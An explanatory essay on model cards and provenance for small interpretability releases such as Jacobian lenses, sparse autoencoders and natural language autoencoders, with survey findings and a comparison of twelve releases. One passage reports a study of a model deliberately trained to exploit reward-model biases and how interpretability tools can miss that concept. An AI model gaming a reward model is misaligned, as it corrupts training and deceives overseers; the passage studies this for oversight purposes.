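# Documenting small open-source interpretability tools: model cards, provenance files and stated limitations

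## Interpretability tools and the documents released with them

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning that studies what a neural network computes between its input and its output. Much interpretability work on language models is now shared as small files. A researcher or hobbyist fits a tool to an open model, uploads the result to a hosting site such as Hugging Face, and writes a page to go with it. The file, called an interpretability artifact, is used to read or change the model's internal states and does nothing without that model. Users depend on the page to learn which model the tool is for, how well it works and where it fails.

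### What the tools read and what they return

A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each token position it holds a long list of numbers, called the residual stream, which every layer reads and updates. The value of that list at one layer and one position is called an activation. According to *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026), the residual stream encodes little more than the identity of the current token at the first layer, and by the last layer a single fixed matrix can turn it into scores for each possible next token.

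An artifact's base model is the model whose activations it reads. The term also has an older meaning, a model that has not yet been trained to follow instructions, and in practice the two meanings conflict. On the Hugging Face page *nla-qwen2.5-7b-L20-av*, the text names Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the model the tool was made from, but the site's model tree lists Qwen2.5-7B, which has different weights, under "Base model".

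A sparse autoencoder (SAE) turns one activation into a short list of features, each with a strength. It learns a large dictionary of directions d₁, d₂, … and approximates the activation h as f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …, where nearly all the strengths f are zero. Training pushes this sum, the rebuilt activation, towards the original. The features have no names, so a person or a language model has to read the passages that activate each one most strongly and write a label. Neuronpedia, a site that hosts such tools, explains in its help page *Sparse Autoencoder* that each SAE corresponds to one layer. The site includes the layer in the SAE's identifier: GPT2-SMALL@9-RES-JB reads the residual stream at layer 9 of GPT-2 Small, and JB stands for its author, Joseph Bloom.

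A Jacobian lens takes in one activation and gives out a ranked list of tokens. CodeKK's *jacobian-lens*, a copy of the README for the code that accompanies the paper by Gurnee and colleagues, has the formula in its shortest form:

lens_l(h) = unembed(J_l h)

Here l is the number of a layer and h is an activation from that layer. Each layer has its own square matrix, J_l, which maps h to the form activations have at the final layer. The last step, unembed, is the model's own output stage, which normalises the vector and multiplies it by W_U, a matrix with one row for each token in the vocabulary. Sorting the tokens by score gives the list.

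The main work is computing J_l. A small change to one number in h at position t passes through the remaining layers and shifts the final-layer vector at every position t′ from t onwards. The derivatives ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_l,t measure how much each final number changes per unit of change in each original number, and together they form a Jacobian matrix. A Jacobian from a single prompt mixes the general effect of an activation with how the model uses it in that text, so Gurnee and colleagues average over t, t′ and 1,000 prompts to get J_l. (If J_l were the identity matrix, the formula would reduce to an older tool, the logit lens, which applies the output stage to h directly.) According to the README, each prompt is 128 tokens long and a fit on about 100 prompts is "usable", which makes the method feasible for one person with one machine.

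*Welcome to the J-Space* (Lin and Chanin, 2026) gives a simple example in which a Qwen model is asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has. The model answers correctly with no written reasoning, and the lens ranks "spiders" first although the word is not in the question.

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two language models. The verbalizer turns an activation into a few sentences of text, and the reconstructor produces an activation from that text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train the two together to minimize the squared distance between the original and rebuilt activations. The objective contains no term for whether the sentences are true. To keep the output readable, they start both models off on summaries of text and add a penalty for drifting too far.

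Releases also include probes, which are simpler. A linear probe takes an activation and outputs a score for one concept that a researcher chose in advance.

### What a small release contains

A complete small release has weights, loading code, a card, metadata and a licence. Hugging Face's *jspace lenses*, a set of Jacobian lenses for five open models, has all of them in some form. The weights come in one file per model, and about a dozen lines of Python download a lens and attach it to its base model. A table lists the number of prompts used to fit each lens (75 or 100) and the base model's revision at the time (the specific commit of its repository). The code is licensed under Apache 2.0, but the lenses for Google's Gemma models are derived from Gemma weights, so the uploader passes on Gemma's terms with them.

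The human-readable page in such a release is its model card, which describes what the model or artifact is, how its makers tested it, what it is for and where it fails. Hugging Face displays the README of every repository under the label "Model Card". *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation* (Bhat, Coursey and colleagues, 2023) points out that Hugging Face does not check the contents, and reports a substantial gap between the intended format and what people write.

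Programs need the same facts in a stricter format. A sidecar file is a small metadata file stored alongside the file it describes. The Hugging Face page *Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct-NLA-L18*, for a small NLA, describes a "configuration sidecar", nla_meta.yaml, that holds the layer number, the prompt template and the two settings that control how an activation enters the verbalizer. The loading code reads these values from the file, and the card advises against entering them by hand.

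The card and sidecar should together record the artifact's provenance, meaning the code, data, base model and settings that produced it. Reproduction means rerunning the original code on the original data, which is impossible if nobody recorded them. Replication means testing the same claim with independent code or data. People use these terms loosely. For example, *JLence*'s developer calls the GitHub project a "from-scratch reproduction" of the lens experiments, but wrote all the code anew from a description of the method, so it is a replication by these definitions. A failed reproduction suggests a problem with the files or the record of them, whereas a failed replication may also mean that the claim does not hold beyond the original setting.

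### The original model card proposal

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018), presented at a conference in January 2019, introduced the model card and proposed that every released model come with one. The card, one or two pages long, was meant to clarify what a model is for and reduce its use in contexts that do not suit it. The proposal responded to failures like those of commercial face recognition systems, which were wrong far more often on darker-skinned women than on other people. These failures came to light only after companies had put the systems to use. An average score over a whole test set hides such failures, so the proposal centres on results broken down by group. Its sample card for a smile detector shows that when the detector labels an older man as smiling, it is wrong much more often than it is for other groups.

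The proposal has nine sections. The right-hand column below gives a judgement of how well each applies when the "model" is a tool for interpreting another model.

| Section | What Mitchell and colleagues ask for | For an interpretability artifact |
|---|---|---|
| Model details | Developer, date, version, type, licence, contact | Carries over, but base model needs the same details |
| Intended use | Purposes, users, uses out of scope | Carries over |
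| Factors | Groups, instruments and environments that affect performance | Needs different factors |
| Metrics | Measures, thresholds, uncertainty | Needs different measures |
| Evaluation data | Datasets, reasons for choosing them, preprocessing | Carries over |
| Training data | The same detail where possible | Carries over, as fitting data |
| Quantitative analyses | Results by factor and by combination of factors | Carries over once the factors change |
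| Ethical considerations | Sensitive data, risks, mitigations | Carries over, with an addition |
| Caveats and recommendations | Remaining concerns, further tests | Carries over |

Mitchell and colleagues invite changes of this kind; they write that authors may tailor the sections to the model and its context.

Of the sections proposed in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, intended use applies best to interpretability tools. The paper recommends listing technology that a reader might confuse with the model, and stating exclusions as bluntly as a warning label does, such as "not for use on text examples shorter than 100 tokens". Interpretability tools are easy to confuse. The card for *nla-qwen2.5-7b-L20-av* warns that its files have the format of an ordinary language model but are of no use as one. *The Jacobian lens*, a tutorial chapter, distinguishes the Jacobian lens from the tuned lens,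 a similar-looking tool trained to agree with the model's next-token prediction. The Jacobian lens has no such target, so agreement with the prediction is the wrong test of its quality.

The Factors section of a model card needs the most rewriting for these tools, though its original headings help. Mitchell and colleagues use "instrumentation" to mean things like the camera and lens that captured a photograph. For an interpretability tool, it means how the user captures an activation, including the layer, the numerical precision, and whether the capture happens before or after normalisation. "Environment" becomes the kind of text the base model is reading, such as an encyclopedia article or a chat, and its language. Groups of people still matter, because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that NLA explanations mention a user's gender or occupation where the text allows an inference, and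 a tool that does this may do it better for some people than for others. This ability also matters for the ethical considerations section, where Mitchell and colleagues ask whether a model uses sensitive data. The author should also state whether the tool can extract such data.

Metrics are harder to document because nobody has a labelled collection of activations to compare against, like the labelled photographs used for the smile detector. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Anthropic's plain-language announcement, says that researchers do not know what an activation encodes, so they cannot check an explanation directly and score the rebuilt activation instead. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues partly address this with test prompts for which they know in advance what information the activation should carry. With either method, a number on the card means little unless the author explains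 what it stands in for.

The nine sections also have no natural place to describe the connection between two models. Unlike an ordinary model, an artifact works only with a specific other model and exact settings. A card could have every section of the original template filled in and still lack the information needed to use the file.

Mitchell and colleagues wrote that a model card's accuracy depends on its author's honesty, and they doubted that anyone could soon standardise cards enough to prevent misleading ones. They recommended outside audits as well.

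### Two differences from an ordinary model

An artifact is valid only for the base model, layer and input format on which its author fitted it. For the lens, this is because J_l is an average over the remaining layers of one network. If a user loads it with another network whose vectors have the same length, the multiplication still runs and produces a ranked list of words, with no error message.

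At least one measurement supports the dependence on the layer. FriendliAI's *nla qwen2.5 7b L20 av* gives results for an NLA that its developer trained at layer 20 of a 28-layer model and then tested on every layer with 2,000 texts. Cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way, was 0.692 at layer 20 and between 0.56 and 0.67 at layers 21 to 25, but fell to 0.215 at layer 27. By contrast, Hugging Face's *nla qwen2.5 7b universal ar* is a single reconstructor for all 28 layers of the same model. Its scores on held-out texts range from 0.98 at best in the early layers to 0.81 at the last.

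Input format covers both the text that goes into the base model and the way the activation goes into the tool. The second is easy to get wrong. The small NLA for Qwen2.5-1.5B scales each activation to a length of about 1.01 and inserts it into the verbalizer at token ID 151655. Hugging Face's *Qwen2.5-7B NLA Affect AV*, a verbalizer for a larger model of the same family, needs token ID 149705 and a scale of 150. Using the second scale with the first tool would give it a vector nearly 150 times too long.

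"Valid only for" describes the cases for which the author has evidence. The tool may also work in other cases, but a user who applies it to them needs new evidence. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw good transfer between different fine-tuned versions of the same model, though they add that they did not study this carefully.

The other difference is how people use the output. When a smile detector makes a mistake, anyone can check it against the photograph. The output of a lens or an NLA is evidence about another system, so an error leads to a false belief about that system. For example, the small Qwen NLA's developer ran it on the question "What's the capital of the country containing Dallas?", and at the word "country" the verbalizer described Japan and its capital, Tokyo. A reader who trusted that description would conclude that the model had Japan in its internal state. The conclusion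 looks absurd only because the reader can see the prompt. Anthropic acknowledges in its announcement that the same kind of error could affect descriptions of a model's internal reasoning, where there is no text to check them against.

Explanations can also mislead by leaving out a concept. In one experiment, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined a model that its makers had deliberately trained to exploit known biases in a reward model, the system that scores answers during training. An NLA from just before the model's midpoint produced explanations that mentioned reward models. NLAs from two-thirds of the way through the model did not, though their explanations often mentioned individual biases. An investigator who had only the later NLAs could have concluded that the model had no representation of reward models.

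Ordinary classifiers also lead their users to form beliefs, such as that a comment is toxic, but a moderator can check that belief by reading the comment. Users of an interpretability tool turn to it because they can't read the activation themselves. Often their only other check is a second tool with its own limitations, so they depend more on the model card than the smile detector's users did.

### A fictional lens as the worked example

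The worked example from here on is a fictional release by a hobbyist who fitted a Jacobian lens to an open model with 4 billion parameters, using 100 prompts of raw English text, and uploaded it to a model-hosting site. The release contains the lens file, ten lines of loading code, a licence and a one-paragraph card that gives the name of the base model and the number of prompts. It has no sidecar file. The hobbyist hopes that strangers will use the lens to study what the model computes before it answers.

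## Surveys and experiments on model cards

A one-paragraph card like the fictional lens's is common on Hugging Face. Since Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards, several groups have surveyed what the cards contain, and some have tested ways to get people to write better ones. Their studies cover models such as classifiers and image generators, and none examines interpretability artifacts separately. They are still useful evidence of what people write when a hosting site gives them an empty page and does not check the result.

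### What 32,000 cards contained

Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024), in *What's documented in AI?*, examined all 74,970 model repositories on Hugging Face as of 1 October 2022 and found a card in 32,111 of them, or 42.8%. (The paper's text gives 44.2%, which does not match its own counts.) The models with cards drew 90.5% of all downloads, so most repositories without one had few users.

A program then sorted each card's text into sections by looking for keywords in headings and contents. A mention of CO2, for example, marked an environmental impact section. The table shows how often the program found five of the sections, both in all the cards and in the cards of the 100 most downloaded models.

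| Section | All 32,111 cards | Top 100 by downloads |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Training details are probably common because they are already in the script that produced the model. Evaluating a model and identifying its limitations take further work after training, which most authors either had not done or had not reported. The popular models did better, but 61 of the top 100 still had no limitations section. After adjusting for the type of model, Liang and colleagues found that the share of cards with a limitations section was falling by about 0.3 percentage points a week, while the share with a training section was rising.

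Nobody knows how often the program put text in the wrong section. Liang and colleagues note that it assigned 89.51% of sections to some category, but that figure includes mislabeled sections. The fictional lens's card gives the number of fitting prompts, so the program might count it as having a training section, but it would find none of the other four sections.

Liang and colleagues also examined the content of the limitations sections. They used software to group sentences with similar meanings, then merged the groups into themes and named them. A section counted towards a theme if it had at least one sentence on it. The first of the three themes was disclaimers, which warn readers against a use or make them responsible for it, as when an author writes that a medical model is not a diagnostic tool. The second was data limitations, meaning gaps and biases in the training data. The third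 was limitations of the model itself, such as a length beyond which it ignores the rest of a text.

Among all model cards with a limitations section, 30.1% discussed data limitations, 27.2% discussed model limitations and 11.6% included a disclaimer. Among cards for the 100 most popular models that had such a section, the figures were 51.4%, 54.0% and 89.2%. The cards in this second group were therefore more likely to include a disclaimer, which can be written without testing anything, than to describe a limitation of the model.

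These percentages leave out every card that had no limitations section. Only 39 of the top 100 cards had one, so 89.2% is about 35 cards. Across the whole site, 17.4% of cards had a limitations section, and 27.2% of those sections discussed the model's own limits, which works out to 4.7% of all cards. Of the sections on use, 58.2% described what the model was for, but only 8.1% described what it was not for.

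### Whether a better card brings more downloads

Liang and colleagues then tried improving some cards. One of the team, a Hugging Face employee, wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that previously had no card or one of at most 100 words. Each new card took about 40 minutes to write and averaged just under 600 words. The team uploaded them in two batches, a week apart, in November 2022. They compared average weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after, and did the same for 92 similar models that kept their poor cards.

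The analysis is a difference-in-differences regression:

Y = β₀ + β₁ · treated + β₂ · after + β₃ · (treated × after)

Y is a model's weekly downloads divided by its average before the change, which stops the biggest models from dominating. "Treated" is 1 for models that received a new card, and "after" is 1 for weeks following the upload. β₂ measures the change that both groups shared. β₃ measures the extra change among the treated models, which is the estimated effect of the cards.

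In the first batch, of 26 models, downloads rose by 2.2%, compared with 2.4% in the control group, so the cards had no visible effect. In the second batch, of 16 models, downloads rose by 29.0% (95% confidence interval: 10.6% to 47.5%), while the control models showed no significant change.

The researchers suggest that Thanksgiving may have hidden an effect in the first batch. But it fell on 24 November that year, within three weeks of both uploads, so it does not easily explain why only one batch showed a gain.

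The comparison group makes this better evidence than the fact that popular models have longer cards. It would support a causal claim if downloads in the two groups would have changed similarly without the new cards. Liang and colleagues drew the control models at random, but they do not report randomly assigning cards within a common pool of models. In their abstract, they describe adding cards only as "moderately correlated" with downloads, and they call for larger randomized studies. One batch had a positive result and the other a null result, so a hobbyist has little reason to expect that spending an hour on a card will bring more users.

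### A hundred cards scored for depth

In a more recent survey, *AI Transparency Atlas*, Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) checked 100 Hugging Face model cards for eleven categories of information. Four were technical: architecture, compute requirements, evaluation metrics and training data. The others were the licence, intended uses, out-of-scope uses, limitations, bias, safety testing and interpretability. They rated each category as detailed, mentioned only or absent. A "detailed" rating required specifics, such as numbers or something a reader could act on.

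More than 90% of the cards covered architecture, evaluation metrics and compute requirements. About 65% mentioned safety evaluation, about 60% bias, about 60% out-of-scope use and about 20% interpretability. Coverage was considerably weaker when scored for depth, because authors often mentioned safety, bias and limitations but rarely described them in detail.

Evaluation appeared in 15.4% of the cards Liang and colleagues counted in 2022 and in more than 90% of those Mamirov and colleagues examined three years later, but the samples differ too much to show that the rate rose by that amount. Liang and colleagues counted every card on the site, including thousands for models that hardly anyone downloaded. Mamirov and colleagues chose 100 cards to span different model types and sizes, and they do not describe a random draw. Among the top 100 models, the rate was already 47% in 2022.

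The two teams also counted different things. In 2022 the program looked for a section, and it stripped tables from the cards before reading them, so it could miss results given only in tables. In 2025 a single superficial statement anywhere in the card was enough for "mentioned only", which still counts as present. Liu, Li and colleagues (2024) used a third method and got a different result. In *Automatic Generation of Model and Data Cards*, they searched 2,495 human-written cards for the words "weakness" and "limitation" and found at least one of them in 30.54%.

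Mamirov and colleagues also found 947 different section names in the cards they examined. Authors put information about usage under 97 different headings, evaluation under 52, training under 38 and licences under eight. This variation makes keyword surveys less reliable, and a person comparing two lenses has to look for the same fact under different headings. Using standard headings takes no extra work, even for a small release.

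### Practice against the original proposal

Bhat and colleagues compared model cards with what Mitchell and colleagues had proposed. They turned the proposal into 22 yes/no questions, such as whether the document describes situations in which to use the model, and applied them to 132 documents. Fifty were cards on Hugging Face, 24 were GitHub READMEs that follow the model card format, and 28 came from companies. The other 30 were a baseline of GitHub model READMEs that never mention model cards.

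For 18 of the 22 questions, fewer than half of the documents had the information. Only 32% described uses to avoid, and 35% discussed bias or ethics. Fewer than 10% gave any measurement to support that discussion. In 45 documents, the author linked to an academic paper without summarizing its key information.

The model cards on Hugging Face were about as informative as the baseline READMEs, although the site publishes guidance on writing cards. The documents from companies, and from GitHub developers who had chosen the model card format themselves, contained more of the recommended information. Bhat and colleagues conclude that promoting model cards from the top down is not enough.

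The study found no significant difference between Hugging Face's 100 most downloaded models and the next 270. Every Hugging Face model in the sample had more than 5,000 downloads a month, so the study compared very popular models with fairly popular ones. Its result therefore doesn't necessarily conflict with the 2022 census, where the top 100 did much better than the rest.

### A tool that prompts authors while they work

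Bhat and colleagues thought that authors write model cards too late, after the work is over, and built a tool called DocML to change this. It runs inside JupyterLab, a program data scientists use to write code in notebooks. A side panel lists the sections of a model card, and hovering over a heading shows a description of what belongs there, with links to good examples. The tool also warns authors about empty sections when they export the card.

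DocML also lets authors link sections of a card to code. The training section, for example, can link to the cells that do the training, and anyone checking the card can jump between them. In the fictional release, a link would connect the statement "fitted on 100 prompts" to the line of code that sets the number.

The researchers tested DocML with 16 people who had experience with notebooks and had shared at least one model. They randomly assigned eight to use DocML and eight to work without it. Everyone received a notebook and a poor, incomplete model card, and had about 20 minutes for each of two tasks. In the first, participants chose between two models in the notebook and completed the documentation for their choice. In the second, they built a new model from the same data and updated the card.

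Three of the eight people given DocML added a section on ethical considerations, and none of the eight without it did. This difference is small, and if three of the sixteen would have written about ethics anyway, there was a 10% chance that random assignment would put all three in the DocML group. A technical fault also kept one of the three from using the tool until the end of the second task.

The researchers planted three errors in the card, in the libraries, the training settings and the description of the data, and did not tell participants about them. Each group had eight people and therefore 24 chances to fix an error. The DocML group fixed nine and the control group ten, so the group using the tool was no better at noticing false statements.

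DocML did help people keep the model card and the notebook consistent. During the first task, six of the eight people without DocML corrected the card but left the notes in the notebook unchanged, so the two disagreed. DocML mostly prevents this because it stores the card's text in the notebook. People without the tool also spent a lot of time scrolling to find the code that a section described, while all but one of the DocML users navigated with the links.

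Bhat and colleagues acknowledge that a lab study cannot test the prompting well, because they had just reminded both groups about model cards. They would have preferred to watch developers over a longer period, but too few people were using model cards for that to be feasible.

### Whether a small team can afford it

The main objection to asking for more documentation is the work it takes. Mamirov and colleagues argue that comprehensive documentation requires dedicated teams for safety evaluation, data provenance and version management, and that organisations in a hurry treat it as secondary. A hobbyist has no team. Better documentation also mostly benefits strangers, and the evidence that a better card attracts users is weak.

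Writing took 40 minutes per card in the 2022 experiment, which suggests that the writing itself is manageable. But the writer was practised and had a background in AI research, and the time did not include testing the models, so this is only a partial answer to the objection.

On the day of release, the author already knows some of what belongs on a model card. The hobbyist in the fictional example knows which base model and prompts were used to fit the lens, and can write that down in a few minutes. Testing how well the lens works on chats or French text takes computing time and perhaps several days, so the objection is a serious one for this kind of information. But the author can still quickly note that nobody has tested the lens on anything except raw English text.

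Software can fill in parts of a model card when it already has the facts. Of the 639 cards with an environmental impact section in the 2022 census, 542 (85%) had text that matched the templates of AutoNLP or AutoTrain, two tools that build models and fill in part of the card. Users of these tools did not have to measure or write anything for that section.

### Cards written by a language model

Liu and colleagues built CardGen, an early system that uses a language model to write the whole model card. It divides the card into 31 questions, searches the documented model's paper and GitHub README for relevant passages, and has the language model answer each question from them. Human raters compared generated and human-written cards for 50 models. Cards generated with Claude 3 Opus scored 7.28 for completeness, compared with 1.92 for the human-written cards. For accuracy, the human-written cards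 scored 6.66, slightly above those generated with Claude 3 Opus (6.56) and well above those generated with GPT-3.5 (4.51).

Liu and colleagues warn that their system can invent facts. They also point out that papers and READMEs may overstate what a model can do, and that a card generated from them will repeat the overstatement.

Toma, Grewal and Bezemer (2026), in *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM*, tested newer models. They took the 1,000 most popular models from a list of 944,178 on Hugging Face, more than twelve times as many as in the 2022 census. They kept only English cards with at least 1,000 words of description, and at most one per organisation. They also excluded adapters, fine-tuned versions and other derivatives, which are the models in the list most similar to interpretability artifacts. The remaining 48 cards were all far longer than a typical card.

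Their first tool, MCTidy, uses a language model to rearrange an existing card under standard headings. It kept a median of 93.8% of the original information, but added or misread something in 10.2% of the subsections. This happened most often in the subsections on intended users and on ethics, each affected in 15 of the 48 cards. Among intended users, it typically added groups that the card's author had not mentioned, such as businesses and educators.

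The second tool, MCGenie, writes a card without using an existing one. Toma and colleagues removed each model's card and gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the remaining readable files, along with the model's paper if there was one. They told it to cite a source for every statement and to write "Insufficient information" where the files did not have the answer. They then converted the generated and human-written cards into vectors that represent their meaning and compared them by cosine similarity. The average similarity for whole cards was 0.9 out of 1.

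Average similarity was lowest, at 0.76 to 0.80, in the sections on caveats, recommendations and the reasons for choosing the data. It was highest, at 0.88 to 0.91, in sections such as those on decision thresholds and results for combinations of groups. These high scores are less impressive than they look because the subsection on decision thresholds was empty in 45 of the 48 human-written cards and the one on combined groups in 44, so the comparison was often between two texts with almost nothing in them. Similarity is also a poor test of factual accuracy, because a sentence with the wrong dataset size means nearly the same as one with the right size.

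Toma and colleagues checked correctness separately by having Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 compare each model card subsection with the files it cited, with GPT-5 settling disagreements. By this test, 26 of the 48 cards (54.17%) had no errors, and the others had one to three faulty subsections. About 60% of the errors were mismatches with the cited file, such as a wrong dataset size or training setting. Another 23% were plausible but unsupported guesses.

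The 54% figure is uncertain. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the two main judges, was evaluating cards it had written. The researchers did not confirm the reported errors by hand, and two of them arose only because the judges had not received all the files.

### What happened without the paper

Toma and colleagues then regenerated the cards with one type of file missing to find out which sources matter. They compared each new card with the first generated card and treated a similarity of 0.97 or higher as no loss. Removing configuration files or tokenizer files changed little, with median similarities of 0.95 and 0.96, while removing the paper lowered the median to 0.91. The effect is much clearer in the number of subsections where the generator reported insufficient information.

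| Subsection | Empty with all files (48 models) | Empty without the paper (26 models) |
|---|---|---|
| Primary intended uses | 0 (0%) | 0 (0%) |
| Out-of-scope uses | 16 (33%) | 19 (73%) |
| Performance measures | 15 (31%) | 21 (81%) |
| Evaluation datasets | 17 (35%) | 23 (88%) |
| Training datasets | 17 (35%) | 17 (65%) |
| Caveats | 12 (25%) | 14 (54%) |
| Recommendations | 11 (23%) | 20 (77%) |

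The columns do not cover the same models. The first includes all 48, but only 26 of those had a paper to remove. The other 22 probably account for many of the blanks in the first column, in which case the paper matters even more than the table suggests.

When information is missing, the generator should leave a blank rather than guess. The first row is harder to judge because the generator described the intended uses of all 26 models without their papers, and it may have inferred some of them from the code or the model's name. Toma and colleagues did not repeat the correctness check on these versions, so it is unknown how many of the descriptions were true.

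Most small interpretability releases resemble the second column more than the first. The fictional lens has no paper. A generator would have only ten lines of loading code, a licence and perhaps the name of the lens file, since MCGenie excludes model weight files. It could probably explain how to load the lens. It could not find out where the 100 prompts came from, which the hobbyist never recorded, or how the lens behaves on French text, which the hobbyist never tested. A generator could save some of the 40 minutes of writing, but the hobbyist would still have to trace the prompts and run the tests.

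### Whether the text is true, and whether anyone uses it

Researchers count what is present partly because quality is hard to score. Bhat and colleagues first tried to rate how well each document covered a subject, but their raters disagreed too much, so they switched to yes/no questions about whether the information was there. Agreement was still only moderate in the second round, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.59, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It reached 0.73 on the three most disputed questions after the team clarified them. Such questions don't check accuracy, so a card that names the wrong base model loses no points for the error.

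Checking a card against its repository goes further, but the repository can be wrong too. In the 2026 study, the generated card for OpenAI's speech recogniser whisper-large-v3 gave 80 channels for the audio input, citing the model's paper, while the configuration file had 128. The paper and configuration file for the language model BLOOM also gave different vocabulary sizes. None of these researchers ran the models they surveyed to check the numbers on the cards.

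There is even less evidence about readers. Liang and colleagues measured downloads, but a program can download a model without anyone opening its page. Participants in Bhat and colleagues' first task chose between two models, a decision a card should help with, but the researchers analysed their edits to the documentation and did not score the choice. For an interpretability artifact, a more direct experiment would give two groups the same lens with different cards and count the false conclusions each group reached about the base model.

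## What recent interpretability releases disclose

Cards for interpretability artifacts vary as widely as those in the general surveys, from a blank page to a short guide backed by an 18-page technical paper.

### From a blank page to a technical paper

The Hugging Face page for *sae-Llama-3.2-1B-131k*, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, displays "No model card", so readers have to infer from the repository's name which model the SAE is for. gghfez's *GLM-4.7-Flash-jacobian-lens* has an empty README, but its page is more useful because gghfez filled in metadata tags for the base model, the WikiText dataset and a licence that forbids commercial use.

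Other cards report measurements but give little context for interpreting them. The card for one set of 26 SAEs consists only of a table listing each SAE's L0 (the average number of features active at once) and reconstruction loss. The row labels contain layer numbers and training settings, but the card doesn't name the base model. A loss of 0.0096 is also hard to interpret without knowing how large the original activations were.

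Neuronpedia's card for its collection of fitted Jacobian lenses is a few sentences long. It names Anthropic's code as the fitting software and links to a page for trying the lenses, but it does not give the number of prompts used for fitting. The documentation for a third-party app, ktangri's *Jacobian Lens Playground*, gives that number as 1,000.

senku21x's *Qwen3-8B Jacobian Lens (jlens)* has a far more detailed card. It lists the text corpus (FineWeb), the number of prompts (1,000), the nine layers covered, the maximum prompt length, the numerical precision and the point in each layer where the code captured activations. It also reports two tests, and there the detail lets a reader catch problems. senku21x ran both tests on a pilot lens fitted on 100 prompts, then uploaded a different lens fitted on 1,000. A note at the bottom of the card admits this and suggests rerunning the tests.

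The same card recommends layers 9 to 27 as the most useful band, based on two thresholds. But 9 and 27 are the first and last layers that senku21x fitted, so the thresholds excluded none of the fitted layers. One threshold requires "top-1 agreement" of at least 0.5, presumably the rate at which the lens's first-ranked token matches the model's. The measured rates run from 1.1% to 14.4%, so every layer passes if 0.5 means 0.5% and fails if it means 50%.

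Some publishers split their documentation between the model card and another document. The *jspace lenses* page on Hugging Face, by the user solarkyle, refers readers to a GitHub repository for "findings, caveats, and every analysis script".

Google does this on a much larger scale for Gemma Scope 2, a suite of SAEs and related tools for ten models in its Gemma 3 family. The card for the instruction-tuned 4-billion-parameter model (Google, *Gemma Scope 2*) explains what is in each folder and which SAE to choose. For most work it recommends a dictionary of 64,000 or 256,000 features with 30 to 60 active at once. The technical paper *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) covers the training data, test results and known errors.

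The comparison below adds seven more releases:

- Two are NLAs already described, *nla-qwen2.5-7b-L20-av* and *Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct-NLA-L18*.
- Two more NLAs come from hobbyists: AlexWortega's *Qwen3-1.7B Natural Language Autoencoder* and anicka's *nla-qwen2.5-7b-universal-av*.
- Carlos4869's *REINS-SAE* has the SAEs for a conference paper on steering models towards refusal.
- Qwen-Scope is a set of SAEs from Qwen, the Alibaba team behind the models of that name.
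- *J-Lenses for Olmo 3 7B across training* has lens data for 24 checkpoints of one open model, saved at different points in its training.

### Twelve releases compared

In the table, "Card" means the item appears on the card or in a metadata tag displayed with it. "Linked" means the card links to another document for the item, and a dash means the item was not found. Each row gives the date of the copy of the card used.

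| Release | Copy read | Base model | Exact revision | Layer | Fitting data | Evaluation | Limitations | Intended use | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EleutherAI, Llama 3.2 1B SAE | 11 Feb 2025 | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| gghfez, GLM-4.7-Flash lens | 2 Aug 2026 | Card | – | – | Card | – | – | – | Card |
| senku21x, Qwen3-8B lens | 9 Aug 2026 | Card | – | Card | Card | Card | – | – | – |
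| *jspace lenses* on Hugging Face | 8 Jul 2026 | Card | Card | – | Card | Linked | Linked | – | Card |
| Google, Gemma Scope 2, 4B | 24 Aug 2026 | Card | – | Card | Linked | Linked | Linked | Linked | Linked |
| *nla-qwen2.5-7b-L20-av* on Hugging Face | 26 Jul 2026 | Card | – | Card | Card | Card | Linked | Card | Card |
| AlexWortega, Qwen3-1.7B NLA | 19 May 2026 | Card | – | Card | Card | Card | Card | – | Card |
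| Carlos4869, REINS SAEs | 31 Aug 2026 | Card | – | Card | Card | Card | Card | Card | Card |
| Qwen, Qwen-Scope, 30B | 23 May 2026 | Card | – | Card | – | – | – | Card | Card |
| *J-Lenses for Olmo 3 7B across training* | 3 Sep 2026 | Card | Card (in part) | Card | Card | Card | Card | – | – |
| *Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct-NLA-L18* on Hugging Face | 24 Jul 2026 | Card | – | Card | Card | Card | Card | – | – |
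| anicka, Qwen2.5-7B NLA | 27 Jul 2026 | Card | – | Card | Card | Card | Card | – | – |

The twelve releases were chosen to show the range, so the counts are not a reliable guide to interpretability releases as a whole. Cards also change over time, and the copy of EleutherAI's page is almost 19 months older than the newest copy in the table, so EleutherAI may have added a card since.

An author may have run a test even where the table shows a dash. EleutherAI may well have evaluated its SAE without reporting it on this page. Qwen's card links a technical report for "more details" without specifying which ones, so the report could contain some of the information missing from that row.

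The marks also don't show differences in quality. For fitting data, gghfez's single dataset tag and senku21x's full configuration both count as "Card". The standard for limitations was also low, since any statement of where the tool or its method fails counted.

By the same standard, the fictional lens would get "Card" for its base model and its licence. Its fitting data is borderline because the hobbyist gave the number of prompts but not their source. The other five columns would have dashes.

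### What the cards leave out

Eleven of the twelve cards name the base model, nine identify the layers and nine name the fitting data. Seven give an evaluation result, five describe a limitation and three explain what the tool is for. Liang and colleagues found roughly the same order in their census, probably because in both cases a card's author already has the facts about fitting, while the other items take further work.

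That explanation doesn't account for cards that omit the exact model revision, which can be found without testing. Only two cards include it. One is solarkyle's. The other is for the Olmo release, where each file name includes the checkpoint it belongs to, but the final model's is labeled only "main", the usual name for a repository's latest version. Most of the other cards give only an address such as Qwen/Qwen3-8B, which leads to whatever files are there at the time of download. If the owner later replaces the weights, readers can't tell from the card which version the lens fits.

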